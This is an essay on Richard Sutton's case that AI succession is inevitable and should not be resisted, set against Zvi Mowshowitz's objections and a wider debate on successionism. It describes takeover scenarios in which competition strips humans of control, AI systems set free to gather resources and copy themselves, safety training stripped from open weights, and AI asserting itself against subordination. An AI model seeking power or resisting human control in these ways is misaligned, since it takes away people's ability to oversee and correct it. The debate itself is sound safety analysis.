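# Zvi Mowshowitz's objection to Richard Sutton's case for AI succession

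## Sutton's argument that AI will and should succeed humanity

AI succession means AI systems taking humanity's place as the most capable and powerful agents, whether or not humans survive. In a series of talks in 2023, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that succession is inevitable and that people should prepare for it without fear or resistance. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, rejects both claims. Successionism is the view that AI succession would be acceptable or good. It has a separate name because many researchers think succession is likely but dread it.

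Sutton is a professor at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. He won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argues that methods that scale with computing power eventually outperform those that rely on knowledge built in by researchers. He considers large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, a "dead end" for superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). So the AI he expects to succeed humanity is an agent with goals that keeps learning from its own experience, rather than a bigger chatbot. He has co-founded a Toronto startup to pursue this idea,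 according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

Mowshowitz is best known in AI circles for long, numbered weekly posts that review and comment on the news. One of them, *AI #16: AI in the UK* (2023), also ran on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the dangers of advanced AI. Mowshowitz objects to Sutton's argument because he thinks humans can still choose the outcome, and because people may rightly value humanity's survival over that of more capable machines.

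### The 2023 talks

Sutton was thinking about minds beyond the human well before 2023. His list of talks, reprinted in the Korean blog fishpoint's *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*, includes a December 2013 talk called "The AI Singularity and Prospects for Digital Immortality". In a 2022 keynote, he urged Alberta to aim at understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become) beings of greater intelligence", in the wording of *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022), published by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where he is chief scientific adviser. He gave three talks on how people should regard AI within six weeks in 2023.

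The earliest, "AI Narratives", on 26 May, was mostly about why people fear AI. Throughout history strong tribes have enslaved or slaughtered weak ones, and people now expect machines to do the same to them. They therefore want to control AI so that it serves only humans. Sutton did not share this wish. According to fishpoint's summary, he expected AI to make the world richer and more interesting.

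On 21 June Sutton spoke in Toronto at a conference of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, in a session with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the institute's director, Gillian Hadfield. They discussed alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people. According to *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat's account of the session for the institute, Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human objectives are the best ones and asked who would have the authority to define them. He argued that people with different goals manage to live together, and that people and AI systems could do the same without perfect agreement. He suggested that in some contexts it might be appropriate to regard AI systems more as citizens than as tools. But he did not want every system to have this sort of freedom, and gave self-driving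 vehicles as an exception, a limit his critics tend to leave out.

"AI Succession", the keynote for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, followed on 7 July. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 340*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, summarised it that September: humanity will create machines that surpass it, and those machines will then take over as the dominant force driving progress. The journalist Garrison Lovely opened a cover story for the magazine Jacobin with two of Sutton's phrases from that July, and Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* repeats them. AI "could displace us from existence", and "we should not resist succession". (The wording about displacement is older than the talk. The roboticist Hans Moravec used it in a book of the late 1990s.)

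A forecast of displacement doesn't by itself tell anyone to stand aside. Sutton needs one argument for the forecast and another for the advice.

### Four steps to inevitability

The clearest version of the forecast is a later one. In September 2025, two years after the Shanghai talk, Sutton laid it out in four steps for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
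2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concluded from these that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He gave no date, but a few months earlier, in Singapore, he had suggested that superintelligent agents would take several decades to develop, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025).

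According to steps 2 and 3, the machines will be built, and according to step 4, their ability will bring them power. Step 1 is presumably meant to rule out stopping the work. A single world authority could decide to halt it, but without one, any country or company that holds back lets the others go ahead. Mowshowitz's objection about human choice applies to this step, which looks weaker than the others. It describes the world as it is now, while the conclusion covers all of the future, so Sutton has to assume that people will not form the necessary agreement later, when the danger or the prize is clearer.

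Sutton's own panel in Toronto had left more room for choice. Rifat reports, among the session's takeaways and points of agreement, that technology often seems to follow an inevitable path, but history is full of unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can matter. This is hard to reconcile with step 1 as Sutton now uses it.

Step 4 has a similar history. Agüera y Arcas told the Toronto audience that people wrongly read intelligence in terms of dominance, and that there are "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is a strange claim, because humans have driven many species extinct, mostly without meaning to. Sutton agreed with him and said that he wanted approaches that avoid dominance. Two years later he told Patel that the most intelligent will end up with the power. The four steps do not specify how power would pass to the machines,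 but the two positions are compatible only if it passes without anyone seizing it, for example through trade or because people hand over one decision after another.

The conclusion also covers more than AI succession, since it includes "augmented humans", people who have extended their own abilities with technology. If such people ran the future, Sutton's conclusion would be true even though AI had not taken humanity's place. Someone who accepts all four steps can therefore still ask which of the two outcomes is coming, and prefer one of them.

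### What the four steps leave out

Sutton's position combines three claims. The inevitability claim is that AI succession will happen whatever people decide. The acceptability claim is that it would not be a bad outcome and people should not resist it. The desirability claim is that it would be better than humans staying in charge.

Steps 1 to 4 bear only on whether succession is inevitable, as Patel's response shows. He agreed with all four steps and with what follows from them, but still said he wanted to steer AI so that the change is good for humans. Sutton allowed that succession could bring "less good outcomes, bad outcomes" as well as good ones. If nothing can stop succession, it makes sense to prepare for it rather than resist it, as Sutton advises. But preparing for succession doesn't require thinking it is good, just as people prepare for earthquakes without approving of them.

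For the other two claims Sutton draws on further premises. He has never set them out as a list, but numbered on from the first four they come to something like this:

5. The present human order is a poor one, and most people have little control over it anyway.
6. Having been here first does not entitle humans to the future.
7. Keeping capable AI systems subservient would be a form of slavery.
8. The arrival of designed minds is a great stage in the history of the universe, and a human achievement.

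Premises 5, 6 and 7 support the claim that AI succession is acceptable. Only premise 8 supports the further claim that it is desirable, with some help from Sutton's general expectation that AI will improve the world.

Premise 5 came up when Patel pressed Sutton on handing power to entities that nobody fully understands. Sutton answered that most of humanity has no influence over who controls the atom bombs or the nation states. He called the current situation "pretty bad" and said that this left him open to change. Humanity's lack of control is a recurring theme for him, and an earlier podcast interview, The Trajectory's *Richard Sutton* (2024), was titled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". Patel replied that someone living under the tsar in 1900s Russia could agree that things were going badly and still want to know what kind of change was on offer before joining a revolution.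 That logic seems right to me, whatever one thinks of the present order.

Dissatisfaction with the present lowers the cost of losing it, and leaves open whether the replacement is any better.

On premise 6, Sutton warned against "the feeling of entitlement" and asked how much control one species on one planet should have over the future. He thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, because other people will want it to go differently, and then they fight. This point applies equally to the people who build the successors, since they are also deciding the future for everyone else. Sutton seems to recognize this. Later in the same interview he said that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called that very important. Probably the most serious conflict in his position is between this condition for an acceptable transition and his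 claim that succession is inevitable, since nobody can volunteer for something that will happen whatever they decide.

### Subservience as slavery

Sutton made the slavery argument at the Toronto session, where he asked whether AI systems must always be tools or servants, or whether some might be more like free individuals. According to Rifat, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical. He also warned that AI systems kept in an inferior status might eventually assert their place as humanity's "successors".

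The warning is about prudence and could be sound even if AI systems have no moral standing, but the ethical argument requires them to have it. Keeping a tractor wholly subservient, for example, doesn't wrong the tractor. Sutton's theory of intelligence gives partial support to the claim that AI systems can be wronged. He told Patel that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence", so on his view any truly intelligent machine is trying to achieve something, and an owner could thwart it. But this definition doesn't settle whether thwarting a goal wrongs a system that may feel nothing.

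Suppose it does wrong the system. Then people should not enslave such machines, but they could comply by freeing them or by never building them. Freeing them would not require letting them succeed humanity, since a society can free its slaves without making them its rulers. To get from free AI systems to ruling ones, Sutton needs step 4 again, the claim that power goes to the most intelligent.

### Dust, stars, life, design

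Premise 8 is the most ambitious part of the case. Sutton asked Patel to set aside being human and take "the point of view of the universe", from which he counted four great stages. In his account, dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities.

Sutton distinguishes the last two stages by whether the maker understands what it makes. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without knowing how the copies work. Parents, for example, produce intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. A designer does understand the product, and so can change it in more ways and at different speeds. Buildings and tools are already designed, but AI would be the first designed thing that can itself design, and Sutton imagined AI systems designing other AI systems until replication was no longer involved. He had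 presented the theme publicly earlier that year, in the talk recorded in Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). He said that people should be proud of bringing this about, and that it is "our choice" whether to regard the results as our offspring or as something alien.

Sutton's sequence of stages is neat enough as natural history, but it has two gaps as an argument for succession. First, the stages so far have mostly added to what was there before. Stars kept burning after life appeared, for example, so the sequence gives no reason to expect designed minds to displace living ones. Second, coming later does not make a stage better. Sutton supplies that judgement himself by treating understanding and the capacity for design as what makes a stage great. Someone who cares more about particular people, or about happiness, could accept the entire chronology without feeling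 any pride.

Sutton has not always been consistent about how good the new stage will be. According to NUS News, he told an audience in Singapore in June 2025 that the outcome of AI development would be an "unalloyed good". By September he acknowledged that bad outcomes were possible.

### Whether humans survive

Sutton neither predicts that AI will kill everyone nor calls for it. Clark says explicitly that the Shanghai talk makes no claim about machines killing people, and reports that Sutton expected a "comfortable retirement" for the species if people manage the transition carefully. How well succession goes therefore depends on what humans do, even where whether it happens does not.

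In a 2015 talk quoted in Obsolete, Sutton asked his audience to suppose a worst case in which "everything fails" and AI kills everyone. He then asked, rhetorically, whether it would be so bad that humans are not "the final form of intelligent life in the ...". He was blunter when Lovely interviewed him for the Jacobin story "Can Humanity Survive AI?". "Biological extinction, that's not the point," he said, adding that the light of humanity, its understanding and perhaps its consciousness, "can go on without meat humans".

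These statements are more consistent than they first appear. Sutton expects and hopes that people will be looked after, but he doesn't make their survival a condition of success, because what he values is intelligence and understanding, which he thinks machines can carry on. Judging by the 2015 remark and the Jacobin interview, he would not consider succession a plain catastrophe even if people didn't get the comfortable retirement he hopes for. Mowshowitz's second objection concerns this part of his view.

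### The position in 2026

Sutton's doctrine has not changed since then, though his emphasis has shifted a little. In September 2025 he told a Shanghai conference that "fear of AI is exaggerated" and that certain people and organisations stoke it for their own benefit, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). The abstract of his UCLA lecture of 10 February 2026, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), describes AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", to be embraced with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". It also argues for decentralised cooperation over central control. The Tech reports that his MIT lecture that May dealt with the design of learning agents.

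Sutton comes closest to softening this view in Sequoia Capital's interview about the new company, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. When one of the hosts asked whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right, he replied, "I don't think that's true at all," and said the world would become more exciting and interesting for humans. He was talking to investors about a startup, and he didn't retract his claim that power will pass to the most intelligent. Humans could lead interesting lives after losing power.

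## Whether AI succession is inevitable

Mowshowitz accepts much of Sutton's forecast. He too expects superintelligence to end up in control if people build it on the present course, and he has described how this would happen in more detail than Sutton does in his four steps. He disagrees with Sutton about whether people can leave that course, and about what they should do if they can't. He made this case in weekly posts from 2023. In one he replied to the economist Tyler Cowen, and in another he reviewed a list of arguments for human extinction that the AI researcher Andrew Critch had collected. Neither discussion mentions Sutton, but both apply directly to his argument.

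### How control could pass without a takeover

Cowen argued that a society should be as wary of wanting less intelligence as of wanting less energy. Mowshowitz agreed about human intelligence, saying he would like people in general to be smarter, but he was less optimistic about AI. He thought society could cope with the disruption to jobs and politics, but he was pessimistic about alignment. He also worried about competition among many superintelligent systems, which he said almost nobody was seriously trying to model.

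His argument about competition, from early September 2023, starts in a world where many people, companies and governments have access to superintelligence. It runs roughly like this:

1. Superintelligent systems outperform humans at whatever their owners let them do.
2. An organisation that hands its decisions to such systems therefore beats one that keeps humans in the loop, where a person has to approve what the system does.
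3. Organisations that insist on human approval lose out, so the survivors are those that have taken people out of the loop.
4. The same pressure rewards owners who relax their systems' moral scruples and set them free to gather resources and copy themselves. Some people will do this out of ideology as well.
5. The systems multiply and their share of the world's resources grows, until humans are no longer in charge and may not survive.

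Suppose two shipping companies use equally good AI systems. One lets its system set prices and sign contracts by itself, while managers at the other review every deal on Monday morning. If the system's judgement is better than the managers', the review delays deals and adds mistakes, so the second company must drop it or lose its customers.

In this scenario, people give power away through a series of sensible decisions, rather than having it seized from them. This supplies the mechanism that Sutton's step 4 lacks.

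Mowshowitz says that this outcome is the default even if every system does what its owner tells it to do, so solving alignment in that sense would not be enough to prevent it. An owner with a perfectly obedient system still has to choose between telling it to wait for approval and telling it to win. The problem comes from the relations between owners, which this kind of alignment does not settle.

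One reader of the post objected that a superintelligence aligned with humanity as a whole could bargain with other superintelligences, and might secure humans a safe share of the universe while they decided what they wanted. This is a fair objection to the claim that humans would die out, but it depends on somebody building such a system and giving it enough power to be worth bargaining with. The outcome would still be AI succession, because AI systems would be the most powerful agents and would negotiate on behalf of a protected human population, and it looks rather like the comfortable retirement that Sutton hopes for.

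Step 2 is the weakest link. Firms already compete under laws that forbid some profitable practices, and a law requiring human approval would remove the advantage of doing without it, provided that someone enforced it on everybody. Mowshowitz expects this to be vastly harder than today's problem of restraining a few companies and governments, because the regulators would be facing systems more capable than themselves or would have to rely on such systems to do the regulating. (The explanation is an inference from his account. He states only the comparison.)

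David Duvenaud tells a similar story on a smaller scale in *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, published by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which hosted Sutton's Toronto session. He expects companies to freeze hiring because next year's AI workers will be better, and the remaining staff to spend more time accepting an assistant's suggestions. But he says the outcome isn't inevitable. He wants people to track AI's influence, regulate it, strengthen their own ability to organise, and learn how to steer civilisation.

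Mowshowitz says people must not build superintelligence until they have solved alignment. He says they also need an answer to the competition problem before anyone builds a second such system, and ideally before the first. If he had solutions to both problems that left humans firmly in charge, he would support going ahead, even at a real risk that everyone dies.

### From "no one is in charge" to "no one can stop it"

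Whether people can wait that long depends on Sutton's step 1. No single authority speaks for humanity, but that doesn't mean nobody can stop a technology. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for instance, countries with no common government phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

A defender of Sutton could reasonably reply that those chemicals had substitutes and that a country that cheated gained little. A country that cheated on a ban on superintelligence might gain an advantage over everyone else. This follows from Mowshowitz's own account of competition, and if that account is right, countries would be strongly tempted to break the agreement he wants.

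The temptation doesn't have to move everyone, either. In a post later that September, Mowshowitz listed reasons why people would build dangerous systems on purpose: money, power, amusement, a belief that AIs deserve freedom, and the fear that others will do it first. An argument against succession restrains only the people it persuades, and the rest may include those who control the computers. The law might not stop them either, because control could pass to AI through ordinary contracts and purchases that violate nobody's rights.

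Lasting enforcement is harder still. In 2023 Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, proposed to the House of Lords a limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations (a trillion trillion) on the training of any one system. Mowshowitz supported sensible limits but thought this one too low, given that GPT-4 already existed. He acknowledged the counterargument that any limit will have to fall over time, because better algorithms and data achieve the same result with less computing. A regulator would then have to watch many more computers, including smaller ones. Another reader similarly objected to his proposals, saying that engineers who know a rival has succeeded usually work out how to copy it, and that the world is full of small private data centres.

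Developers also cannot take back a system once they have published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Mowshowitz cited an estimate that removing the safety training from Meta's published Llama 2 had cost $800 and taken a few hours.

Mowshowitz's one example of a lasting ban comes from the television series *Star Trek*, in which humanity outlaws genetic enhancement after a war against enhanced humans and keeps the ban for centuries. He found this hard to believe, since the Federation periodically fights for its existence and any species that used genetic enhancement would have a decisive advantage.

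Mowshowitz thinks restraint is worth attempting partly because it is easier early. A government can either limit access to a dangerous technology or let everyone have it and police how they use it, and he predicted that limiting access to AI would require less surveillance. He also cited AI Policy Institute polling as evidence that the public doesn't want superintelligence, though he warned that the questions were probably not neutral.

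Mowshowitz's best argument here is that if people can't solve today's coordination problems, such as commercial pressure on the labs and rivalry with China, there is little reason to expect them to solve the much harder ones that would follow superintelligence. This works well against anyone who wants to race ahead and still expects humans to stay in charge. It has less force against Sutton, who expects humans to lose control and accepts it.

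One way around the coordination problem is for a single company or government to develop advanced AI first and prevent all others from following. Mowshowitz said that anyone with this plan needs to own it, "and all of its implications". He was still weighing the choice between one dominant system and many competing ones when The Cognitive Revolution interviewed him for *Pick Your Poison*. A single controller could avoid the competition that strips humans of power, but everyone else would depend on that controller's goodwill.

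### Attempts at restraint in 2026

The record before 2026 favoured Sutton. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Six months later there had been no pause, and Mowshowitz noted that people had talked a lot and understood the dangers better, but still had to act.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI builds better AI. Such complaints usually come from outside the industry, but these signatories work for the companies that any such effort would slow down.

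Some of their employers have gone further. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A lab might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Later that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

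These proposals weaken the idea that restraint is unthinkable. Step 3 of Sutton's argument is that researchers will not stop at human-level intelligence, but two of the people best placed to continue have now said they would stop under certain conditions. However, a promise to stop is easy to make before the moment arrives, and both companies are still building stronger models.

The proposals are also modest next to what Mowshowitz asked for in 2023. Amodei opposes a general pause, and a wait of 60 to 90 days between models would slow the process without setting an end point. OpenAI's limits would rise over time. They also depend on measuring how far a system exceeds human ability. OpenAI suggested using how well a model predicts text, but within days Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that developers could easily game that measure. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz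 discussed the need to pace development and why modest prudence may not be enough.

Only governments can force an unwilling company to take part, and the US Congress hasn't done so yet. By early December 2026 its members had put forward three major proposals: Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law. Even if one passed, Sutton's point about the missing world authority would still apply to everyone beyond the reach of US law. The events of 2026 therefore show more willingness to restrain AI than step 1 suggests, but very little ability to do so yet.

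### What a temporary delay is worth

Suppose Sutton is right that no restraint will last. It might still matter a great deal how long it takes to fail.

Suppose people hold back succession, but each year there is a 2% chance that their restraint breaks down for good and succession follows at once. (The figures here are invented.) The chance that restraint lasts a century is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so succession within 100 years is about 87% likely. Over a thousand years it is practically certain. That could fairly be called inevitable, but the average wait is 1 divided by 0.02, or 50 years. If the yearly chance is 20%, succession is also certain in the long run, but the average wait is only five years.

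Most people would prefer the first case to the second, though someone who cares only about the final result has no reason to. Fifty years is long enough to raise children and see them grow up. Researchers could also use the time to work on alignment and on the competition problem, and if they solved both, the final result might be different. Mowshowitz would like people to use such time to make humans more intelligent, which he thinks would improve their chances of surviving advanced AI. In a remark quoted by Turing Post, Sutton treats enhanced humans as an intermediate stage, to be succeeded by AIs.

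Whether succession is inevitable also depends on how the yearly risk of restraint failing changes over time. A fixed risk, however small, makes failure certain eventually. But if the risk starts at 2% and shrinks by a twentieth every year, as governments get better at enforcement, restraint has about a 67% chance of lasting forever. If it instead grows by a twentieth every year, because computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, the chance that restraint has failed reaches 50% after about 20 years, compared with 34 at a steady 2%. Sutton's claim therefore requires not only that there is no world government today, but also that enforcement never permanently gets ahead of the technology. Leahy's falling limit suggests that it may not, but that is a prediction about institutions, which people can influence.

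The same mistake turns up in arguments about pausing AI. In September 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause. One of her arguments was that any realistic pause would be incomplete, and that developers would work around it or wait for it to end. But the fact that a pause will end is not a reason to oppose it, unless it does harm in the meantime or the time gained is useless. Mowshowitz thought her real reason was that she believed alignment was already going well, which would make the time less valuable.

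### From "it will happen" to "do not resist"

Sutton says people should not resist succession at all, and Turing Post quotes him as saying it "need not be viewed as bad in any way".

Mowshowitz had encountered a cruder version of this argument in July 2023. Critch reported that about 5% of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction believed that evolution is inevitable and that people should embrace it, so humans should give way to fitter machines and die out, as almost all species do. Critch firmly disagreed but asked others to treat the view with respect. Mowshowitz was less patient in *AI #22*. He denied that the result was inevitable and added that "even if it was that does not mean one should embrace bad things".

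This is logically correct, as the earthquake case showed. Sutton doesn't call for extinction, so his view isn't quite the one on Critch's list, but his inference has the same gap if he relies on inevitability alone.

A more careful argument from the forecast to the advice starts with the risks of resistance. Resistance could provoke conflict between countries, or between people and AI systems, and Sutton has warned that systems kept in an inferior position might assert themselves. If resistance can't change anything, people would be taking these risks for nothing and would do better to prepare, even for something they dread.

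But the argument only works if resistance changes nothing. Even if resistance can't prevent succession, it might delay it or alter its form. Mowshowitz complained in *AI #22* about a similar blind spot among accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. He said they often talk as if they had an accelerator and a brake but no steering wheel. Sutton does accept that people can influence the form succession takes. He can still argue that some kinds of resistance are reckless or would make the transition worse, but he would have to do so case by case. Someone who thinks succession would be a disaster could accept every such argument and keep looking for a kind of resistance that works.

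## Whether preferring humans to AI successors is justified

Even if people could prevent AI succession, they would need a reason to do so if the successors were going to be wiser and happier than they are. Mowshowitz gave his reason in his September 2023 post answering Cowen, in a passage replying to Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher who thinks people should regard AIs as their descendants. The passage doesn't mention Sutton, but it applies to his argument too, because both he and Hanson compare AIs to children. Sutton told Patel that people could see AIs as "our offspring" and celebrate their achievements. If that is right, being replaced by AI is more like being outlived by one's children than like being conquered.

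According to Mowshowitz, Hanson believes that AIs are humanity's metaphorical children and matter morally as much as humans do. On this view, people should let fitter minds replace theirs, try to pass on some of their values, and accept that most of what they care about will disappear. Mowshowitz disagrees. He thinks it is "good and right to care about such distinctions" as that between a human and an AI, and to value what he chooses to value.

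### Hanson's argument from descent

Hanson means the comparison more literally than Mowshowitz suggests. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), published a month before Mowshowitz's reply, he calls AIs "literally our descendants". He defines genes as whatever parts of people code for their own and their descendants' behaviour, and says that most human "genes" in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. In his view, developers are now giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and respect for law, and those AIs will pass them on to the AIs they help to build. Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, so Hanson considers it an evolutionary mistake to fight AIs because they seem strange.

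Even if all of this is true, it doesn't determine what people should value. Contraception is often a mistake by the same evolutionary standard, but that isn't a reason to avoid it.

The definition is also not enough to support Hanson's conclusion. Human grandchildren inherit both culture and DNA, so someone who wants to favour descendants still has to choose between them and the AIs. Hanson answers by analogy that it would be silly to stop people from leaving Earth on the grounds that their descendants in space might one day dominate those who stayed behind. But he allows that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be poorly suited to space. Applied to AI, that exception would cover almost everyone, since few people expect their grandchildren to outcompete a superintelligence.

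Hanson still holds the view. Info-Tech Research Group's later interview, *Robin Hanson*, is headed "AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)".

### What exactly Mowshowitz objects to

People may dislike the idea of AI succession for different reasons. They may suspect that the successors would have no value, because a machine that feels nothing has no life that can go well or badly. They may object that succession would kill or displace people alive now without their consent. Or they may prefer their own kind, and think they are entitled to, even if the successors are better.

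If AI successors were conscious and flourishing and took over with everyone's agreement, only the preference for one's own kind would still count against them. Mowshowitz clearly has this preference, and defends it by saying he may value what he chooses. He also says in passing, without giving an argument, that any superintelligence people could build at the time would lack "inherent value". He expects AI to destroy the people alive now, along with much else he cares about. He doesn't bring up consent in his reply to Hanson.

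Mowshowitz says he would not expect to value a smarter version of GPT, except as a means to other things. He may mean that there would be nothing in it to value, or that it might have value but he would owe it no loyalty. On the first reading, he would have to reconsider if researchers showed, for example, that such a system was conscious. On the second, he could accept that finding and still prefer humans.

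### Smarter humans and a smarter GPT

Mowshowitz isn't attached to the human mind as it is now. He expects to care about more intelligent humans just as he cares about people today. He also expects enhanced humans to preserve the people and things he values.

His own example casts doubt on that second expectation, because the enhanced humans in *Star Trek* wanted power and lacked ordinary moral qualms. Mowshowitz answers that superintelligence would be worse because it would be far more alien and could copy and speed itself up, which the enhanced humans could not easily do. These differences make enhancing humans safer than building superintelligence, but enhancement could still be dangerous.

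His expectation about whom he would care for faces a different problem. If surgeons replaced a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, Mowshowitz would presumably still care about her after the first chip, and it is hard to name the chip at which he should stop. If he never stopped, he would end up caring about an entirely artificial mind, and he would need a reason not to care at all about an identical mind built in a factory.

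The best answer is that love depends partly on history. A man still loves his wife after she has changed a great deal over forty years, but he would not transfer that love to a stranger with exactly her character. Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, applies a similar idea to the species in *Why I am not a successionist*. She accepts very gradual improvement if each generation comes from the one before and endorses the next, as she thinks happened when chimps evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a world in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

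On this view, she might accept uploading, in which computers run faithful simulations of people, as long as every person in the chain of descent got a full life. She is unsure about editing herself gene by gene into her own distant descendant, but thinks she might agree if she could reflect on each step.

Mowshowitz can defend his preference for humans by distinguishing minds that grow out of people from minds that replace them, but a distinction between brain tissue and silicon would be harder to defend. Even the first distinction is blurry for GPT, because it learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which Hanson would count as descent. The agents Sutton wants to build would learn mainly from their own experience, so they would have a weaker claim to be humanity's offspring than the chatbots he considers a dead end.

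### The speciesism charge

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight only because of its species. According to Lovely's Jacobin story, *Can Humanity Survive AI*, Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Hanson makes a milder version of the charge in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), attributing fear of AI partly to prejudice against "a metal mind".

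The charge rests on an impartial view of value, according to which only a mind's qualities matter, such as whether it is conscious, happy or wise, and not what it is made of or where it came from. Someone who holds this view and wants as much wellbeing as possible should accept replacement by beings who would have more of it. Panickssery concedes part of this, saying it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans.

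But a person can avoid speciesism and still oppose succession. Giving a conscious machine's interests full weight would rule out torturing it for fun, but would not obviously require giving it control of the planet.

Hanson complains that people treat AIs as alien "others". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds two claims in this complaint. The first is that AIs will be more like humans than people fear, and the second is that future humans will be less like present ones than people assume. If both are true, fearing AIs more than future humans is just favouritism. Carlsmith isn't convinced that AIs will be so similar. Training them to do human jobs may not give them human values, and the laws that protect people may stop working once AIs hold most of the power. He also thinks it is reasonable to fear those who are different if the difference is that they like killing people.

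Carlsmith takes the point about future humans more seriously. Human values have changed enormously, and people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't lock in theirs. But being glad proves little, he says, because creatures who loved suffering would also be glad that nobody had prevented them from existing. The better question is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after thinking it over. Aristotle might be, if someone could persuade him that slavery was wrong. Hanson, however, doesn't think reasoning drives most changes in values, which suggests the Greeks would still be horrified after reflection. If so, it is hard to see why anyone should follow their example and let future values change freely. This is a good reply to Hanson, but it also raises a problem for Mowshowitz, because if values drift that far without AI, keeping humans in charge may not preserve what he cares about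 either.

Some also defend humanity on impartial grounds. *A case against successionism for Galaxy-brain Gavin* (Gavin is a nickname for someone who takes the impartial view) contrasts humans, whom evolution shaped through countless rounds of improvement, with AI, which people designed. Sutton draws the same contrast but prefers the designed minds. We can't tell from their origins which kind of mind would have the better life.

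### Families and kinder strangers

Panickssery's main argument appeals to partiality. She prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits, and would not kill or sterilise her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She complains that successionists leave no place for this sort of preference. If human extinction were nearly inevitable, she would agree with building a worthy AI successor, but she objects to choosing extinction just because the successor is better.

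She doesn't claim her preference binds everyone. In a reply to a reader, she said it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to their own. But she expects most people to share an interest in the species' survival, and so to be willing to defend it together. Her position fits well with Mowshowitz's claim that he may value what he chooses.

The comparison is powerful partly because it involves killing or sterilising relatives, which would be monstrous even if nobody replaced them. If the relatives instead freely decided to have no children, lived long and happy lives, and left the house to kind strangers, many people would find that sad, but it would be much harder to say that anyone had done wrong.

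Panickssery also describes her preference as hardwired by biology, which exposes her to the same objection as Hanson. One reader replied that he had a hardwired preference for hurting people who opposed him, and worked hard to suppress it. He added that people can love beyond their kin, and that humans might one day create beings who inspire more love than humans do, though he would want to meet them first.

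A more serious difficulty is that loyalty to humanity gives humans a reason to resist succession but gives nobody else a reason to give way. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a post from the blog No Set Gauge, defends "a certain territoriality", meaning that people may have goals and protect their place in the universe without proving that this is objectively best. A reader objected that AI researchers could claim the same permission to build successors, and that the AIs could then claim it for themselves and take everything. The objection seems right, so opponents of succession need an argument about harm or consent to say that developers must not impose it on people.

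### Patel and Sutton on raising successors

When Sutton brought up kinship in their 2025 interview, Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that people would still worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Being related to one's successors is therefore not enough, because their values also matter.

In Patel's own version of the comparison, parents try to raise children who will behave decently if they ever hold power, though they shouldn't plan for their son to become president and their daughter to run Intel. He wanted the same for AI. Sutton questioned the word "prosocial" and asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education. He suggested honesty and a willingness to refuse harmful requests.

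Sutton conceded that people might teach general principles that make good developments more likely, and added his condition that change should be voluntary. But he expected children to keep developing values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents.

Sutton's question about universal values is fair, but it isn't a reason to leave values out, because the designer of a learning agent has to give it some goal. Earlier in the interview, Sutton explained that an agent's reward is "arbitrary". For a chess player it is winning, and for a squirrel it may be nuts. The only general reward he wanted to add was for understanding the environment better, and an agent could earn plenty of that without caring about people at all.

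The people who build an AI successor would be more responsible for its character than parents are for a child's, because designers choose what an agent will find rewarding and parents don't choose this for their children.

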